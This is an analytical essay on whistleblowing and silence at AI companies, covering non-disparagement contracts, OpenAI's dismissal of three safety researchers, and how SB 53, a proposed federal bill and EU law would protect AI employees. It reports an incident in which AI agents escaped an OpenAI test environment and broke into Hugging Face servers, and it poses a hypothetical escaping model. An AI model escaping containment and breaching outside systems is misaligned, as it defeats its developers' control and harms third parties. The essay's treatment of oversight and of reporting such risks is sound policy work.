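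Companies have some reason to worry about public criticism from insiders. Spider's Web notes that employees who criticize their employer are not necessarily impartial, and may misjudge a risk or lack the full business context. But a company can correct mistaken critics in public without imposing a lifetime ban on criticism, which also silences critics who are right.

### Contractual silence and a climate of silence: an analysis

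The comparison between these disputes and Morrison and Milliken's theory is an inference. News coverage of the disputes does not discuss the theory, and no known study has measured organizational silence inside an AI company.

A contract can silence someone who would otherwise speak. A former OpenAI researcher might have had a clear concern, no fear of colleagues' disapproval and a journalist to talk to, and still have kept quiet to protect a million dollars of equity. Morrison and Milliken's model describes a belief that current employees form together by watching their managers. Former employees no longer take part in that process, but a lifetime clause still applies to them.

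Contracts and climates of silence also tend to cut employees off from different audiences. The OpenAI and Google clauses restricted what people could say outside the company, and the signers of the Right to Warn letter complained that they could take concerns only to their own companies. A climate of silence discourages people from telling their managers. An employee who faces only the contract can still speak up internally, as Liguori did, but has nowhere else to go if managers refuse, while one who faces both has nobody to tell.

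The remedies differ as well. OpenAI's message of May 23 freed many former employees to criticize the company as soon as they read it. No letter could end a climate of silence so quickly, because employees who distrust management would probably distrust the letter too.

An unenforced clause could still contribute to a climate of silence. It is less ambiguous than the missed promotion in Morrison and Milliken's example because the prohibition is in writing. Employees who read it may reasonably conclude that management dislikes criticism in general, including criticism made in a meeting.

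A company's record of never enforcing such a clause may not reassure departing employees, because they could lose so much. If a departing employee with $1.7 million in equity thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would cancel it, the expected loss from criticizing the company would be $170,000. Altman's statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity could be true and the threat could still have kept people quiet, because a company doesn't need to enforce a clause that everyone obeys.

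Liguori made a similar point when she told Ette Media, in *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), that there is a distinction between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries." Google's assurance about employees who leave suggests that she was right about that boundary, but Google gave it only after she had taken the risk.

The evidence that these clauses produced a climate of silence is weak. Employees cannot fear a clause that they don't know about or have forgotten. OpenAI's exit agreement forbade people to reveal that it existed, so it could silence those who left without affecting the beliefs of many who stayed. Its disclosure caused an uproar among current staff, which suggests that it surprised at least some of them. Google DeepMind employees had signed their contracts, but some apparently checked the wording only after Liguori spoke out. If they had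 kept quiet before then, the clause was probably not the main reason.

Events at Google DeepMind also fit the 2000 model only in part. A senior manager's refusal to discuss Nimbus and the disappearance of Liguori's posts are signals that could produce a climate of silence. Yet dozens of employees discussed the clause on a company platform that managers could presumably read, and hundreds had signed the petition to Pichai. That is a lot of open dissent for a workforce with a strong climate of silence. Staff may have felt safe objecting as a group but still kept quiet about concerns that only one or two of them knew about, such as a failed safety test.

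## Dismissals at OpenAI and the laws meant to protect AI employees, 2025 to 2026

### Three researchers lose their jobs

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, a month before the dispute over Google DeepMind's contracts became public. The *Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissals on October 1, 2026. OpenAI said in a statement that an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

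Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of a July 2026 incident in which AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Wang was a program manager.

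Each of them described a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally, never in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni said he had heard that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations." His remark appears in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a *Fortune* opinion piece by Karl Koch and two other advocates for AI whistleblowers.

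On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that they did not believe they had ever dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Balesni had been seeking commitments from several companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. By the researchers' account, board members and senior executives knew about this work, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. The three also denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a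 technology news site.

OpenAI replied the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information." It has not disclosed which information they mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. The researchers mention a rumor about a board-level memo and say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them.

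Much depends on how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, but the researchers wrote that during the Hugging Face investigation "internal policies were being developed in real time." Their letter says Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies of the time, which leaves open whether he broke one unintentionally. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the policies and the messages.

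On September 12, Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have. Less than three weeks later, the company dismissed the man who dealt with one such evaluator, which Koch and his co-authors see as a contradiction. The timing is awkward for OpenAI, but a company can want evaluators to have access and still object to how an employee provides it.

An earlier dismissal is just as hard to judge from outside. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026. The article is an opinion piece in Tech Policy Press by advocates of stronger protection. A few weeks before her dismissal, the executive had objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns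 and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

### What colleagues may conclude

Morrison and Milliken's 2000 model suggests how these dismissals could affect people who still work at OpenAI. As with the missed promotion in Morrison and Milliken's example, colleagues have to guess whether the dismissals were punishment for speaking up. Applying the model here is an inference, since neither the researchers nor the press coverage mentions it.

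A justified dismissal could frighten employees as much as an unjustified one if the company keeps its reasons secret. If Korbak had broken a written rule by sending METR a file meant to stay inside the company, which nobody has reported, colleagues who knew this would learn to obey the rule. But those who knew only that he talked to METR and lost his job might learn to avoid METR. Wang drew the more frightening conclusion, writing that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why."

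OpenAI may have good reasons for saying little, since details could expose information it wants to protect, invade the researchers' privacy or weaken its position in a lawsuit. But this leaves its remaining staff with three fairly detailed accounts from the people it dismissed and only a general denial from the company.

The evidence that OpenAI staff are afraid is limited and comes mainly from Korbak and colleagues, who no longer work there and have an interest in showing that their dismissal did harm. Forlini describes continuing controversy among employees, so at least some were still talking. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the Pacing the Frontier petition, which suggests that many were willing to take a public position before the dismissals.

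### California's SB 53

In September 2025, California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, the first state law with protections written for AI employees. It took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier developers," companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

SB 53 protects "covered employees," meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths from a loss of control over a model. A covered employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The company may not punish an employee for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

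The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the company has violated SB 53's safety and transparency rules, for instance by making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

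An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This rule helps when the two sides give different reasons for a dismissal, as they did in January, but it probably would not have helped that executive, because child-safety concerns do not normally involve a catastrophic risk as SB 53 defines it. A court deciding whether to order temporary relief must also consider the "chilling effect" on other covered employees. This is similar to Morrison and Milliken's concern with what colleagues learn from one person's treatment.

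Critics think the law protects too few people. An article by Winshell (2025) is headlined *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. Late changes to the bill removed contractors from its whistleblower protections, according to a California Assembly analysis. LawAI, a legal research group, points out in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* that AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behavior. It is also unclear which employees are covered. A broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team.

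LawAI also objects to the size of the harm required, since New York's general whistleblower law protects warnings about significant harm to even one person. The restriction to three kinds of conduct rules out the danger of a person directing a model to carry out a huge cyberattack. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so SB 53 would give little help to a Californian who shared Sofia Liguori's objections to Google's work for the Pentagon.

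Employees not covered by SB 53's whistleblower provisions still have some protection under California's general whistleblower law, which covers any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 gave companies new legal duties, so the general law also protects employees who report breaches of those duties. It would protect a marketing employee who reports that the company has ignored its published safety framework, but not one who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

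### The proposed federal Act

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, whatever the size of its models. It would cover reports to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or someone inside the company with authority to act.

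The bill defines an "AI violation" to include any breach of federal law connected with AI, and any failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. It also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

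Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a person who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to federal court if no final decision came within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that covers legal costs. Employers could not use a contract to waive these rights or to force the dispute into private arbitration. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* notes that Congress has passed similar laws for other industries, including nuclear energy in 1978.

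In July 2026, PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, still listed the bill in committee. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. In August, Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave these protections their best chance of a vote. They credit it with extending protection to contractors, but the 2025 bill already covered them.

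### One warning under different laws

A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, an OpenAI employee in California who tests models for dangerous abilities warns the FBI that a model under test could escape and reach outside systems. She has test results to support this. OpenAI learns of the warning and dismisses her.

Current federal law would probably not protect her. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act uses the "substantial and specific danger" standard, but according to Sayidali and colleagues, it covers only government employees. Private-sector laws mostly protect reports about particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of listed companies, but only if they report securities or shareholder fraud or a breach of securities rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers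 to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. A warning that a model might escape does not obviously concern any of these.

Under SB 53, her job very likely makes her a covered employee, and the FBI is a federal authority. The law also covers this kind of danger, since a model that escapes and attacks other computers is evading its developer's control. However, the harm she describes must be large enough to count as a catastrophic risk. It would not be if she expects the model to break into another company's servers and do $20 million of damage, but it would be if she has reason to think the model could disable hospital equipment and kill hundreds of people.

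SB 53's threshold is based on how much harm an incident could cause, and likelihood matters only because the risk must be foreseeable and material. A near-certain loss of $900 million therefore falls short, while a much smaller chance of losing $2 billion might qualify. The law does not define how likely a risk must be to count as material. An employee with early test results may have no sound way to estimate the likelihood or size of a loss, and she would have to decide whether to risk her job before a court ruled on whether her estimates were right.

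She might avoid the threshold by reporting a violation. If OpenAI had promised in its published framework to test its containment but skipped the tests, she could report that under SB 53 even if the likely damage were small.

Under the proposed federal Act, she would need a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific, but she would not need to predict 50 casualties. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not required a catastrophe under this standard. A break-in at one company might still lead to argument over whether it endangered public safety or national security.

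Their account omits a further condition. The bill protects reports about a *failure to respond* to a danger, so an employee who went to the FBI before her managers knew of the problem might have no failure to report. She would be in a stronger position if she had told them first and they had done nothing.

The table compares four versions of the warning. It assumes that each person has reasonable grounds and, in the last column, that the company has already failed to respond.

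| Who warns the FBI, and about what | Current federal law | SB 53 | Proposed federal Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tester: the model could kill hundreds | Probably no protection | Protection | Protection |
| Safety tester: the model could do $20 million of damage to another company | Probably no protection | Only if she also reports a violation | Arguable |
| Contractor: the model could kill hundreds | Probably no protection | No protection | Protection |
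| Salesperson employed by the company: the model could kill hundreds | Probably no protection | Only if she also reports a violation | Protection |

### Protection in the European Union

In the European Union, Article 87 of the AI Act extends the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act, with effect from August 2026. The Directive protects employees, contractors, former workers and job applicants, as well as their relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 does not protect relatives, which LawAI considers a strong deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco area, where both spouses often work in AI.

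The Directive also protects a worker who goes public if an earlier report to the authorities brought no appropriate action in time, or if there is an imminent danger to the public interest. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal Act expressly protects a person who goes to a newspaper.

The European protection still depends on a breach of EU law, so it might not cover a danger that violates no rule. This matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and failing to do so is a breach. The tester in California would have difficulty using the protection, since each EU country applies the Directive through its own national law.

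### The case for confidentiality

A detailed account of how a model escapes its test environment could help someone make another model do the same. Companies also hold information about partners and victims, and Hugging Face might have been reluctant to share details of its security with OpenAI's investigators if any of them could pass those details on. These risks make OpenAI's statement that it cannot do its work "without a high degree of trust" more persuasive. The dismissed researchers accept part of this argument, since they stress that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents.

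California's SB 53 lets covered employees take information outside the company but exempts their reports from the state's public records law. Before passing a report to other officials, the attorney general must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The law's approach is narrower than the Right to Warn letter's request that employees be free to go public when other processes fail, but it answers the most serious security objection.

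Whistleblower protection works only if the officials who receive a warning can understand it. LawAI argues that California's agencies still need specialized expertise to assess AI risks. METR has that expertise, but neither SB 53 nor the federal bill lists independent evaluators among the people an employee may warn. If OpenAI did dismiss Korbak for how he spoke to METR, those conversations alone would probably not have counted as protected disclosures under either text, though a concern he raised with his manager might have. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, which the legislation leaves to the company.

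### Fear and futility in the legislation

All these measures forbid retaliation, so they mainly address the fear behind defensive silence. How much they reduce that fear depends on whether employees believe the penalties will deter companies. California's labor commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, while other violations of SB 53 can cost up to $1 million. LawAI doubts that $10,000 would deter a company with revenue above $500 million. A lawsuit could cost the company far more, but the employee has to bring it, probably after losing her job.

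SB 53 does more than the federal bill to address employees' expectation that reporting a problem will change nothing. The federal bill does not require a reporting channel or a reply. Under SB 53, large developers must let covered employees report anonymously through an internal channel and must update the person each month on the investigation and any action taken. They must also share the reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, except those a report accuses, so a manager cannot simply bury a warning. The EU Directive similarly requires employers with at least 50 workers to have a reporting channel and to give feedback within three months of acknowledging a report.

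Employees may not feel safe enough to use the Californian channel. LawAI warns that a company could often work out who sent an anonymous report, particularly if only a small group can use the channel. SB 53 also lets employees use the channel if they act in good faith, but protects them from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their belief. An employee with an honest but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53.

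In a monthly update, a company can also report that it has decided to do nothing. SB 53 requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks, but not to remove a danger because an employee reported it. If the hypothetical tester turns to the attorney general, that office has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law, and LawAI finds no federal authority with established jurisdiction over such risks. She could therefore win her job back while the model she warned about stayed in use.

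SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized information about employees' reports each year from January 2027. This could show other employees that people do come forward, but the law does not require the attorney general to say whether any report led a company to change its practices.
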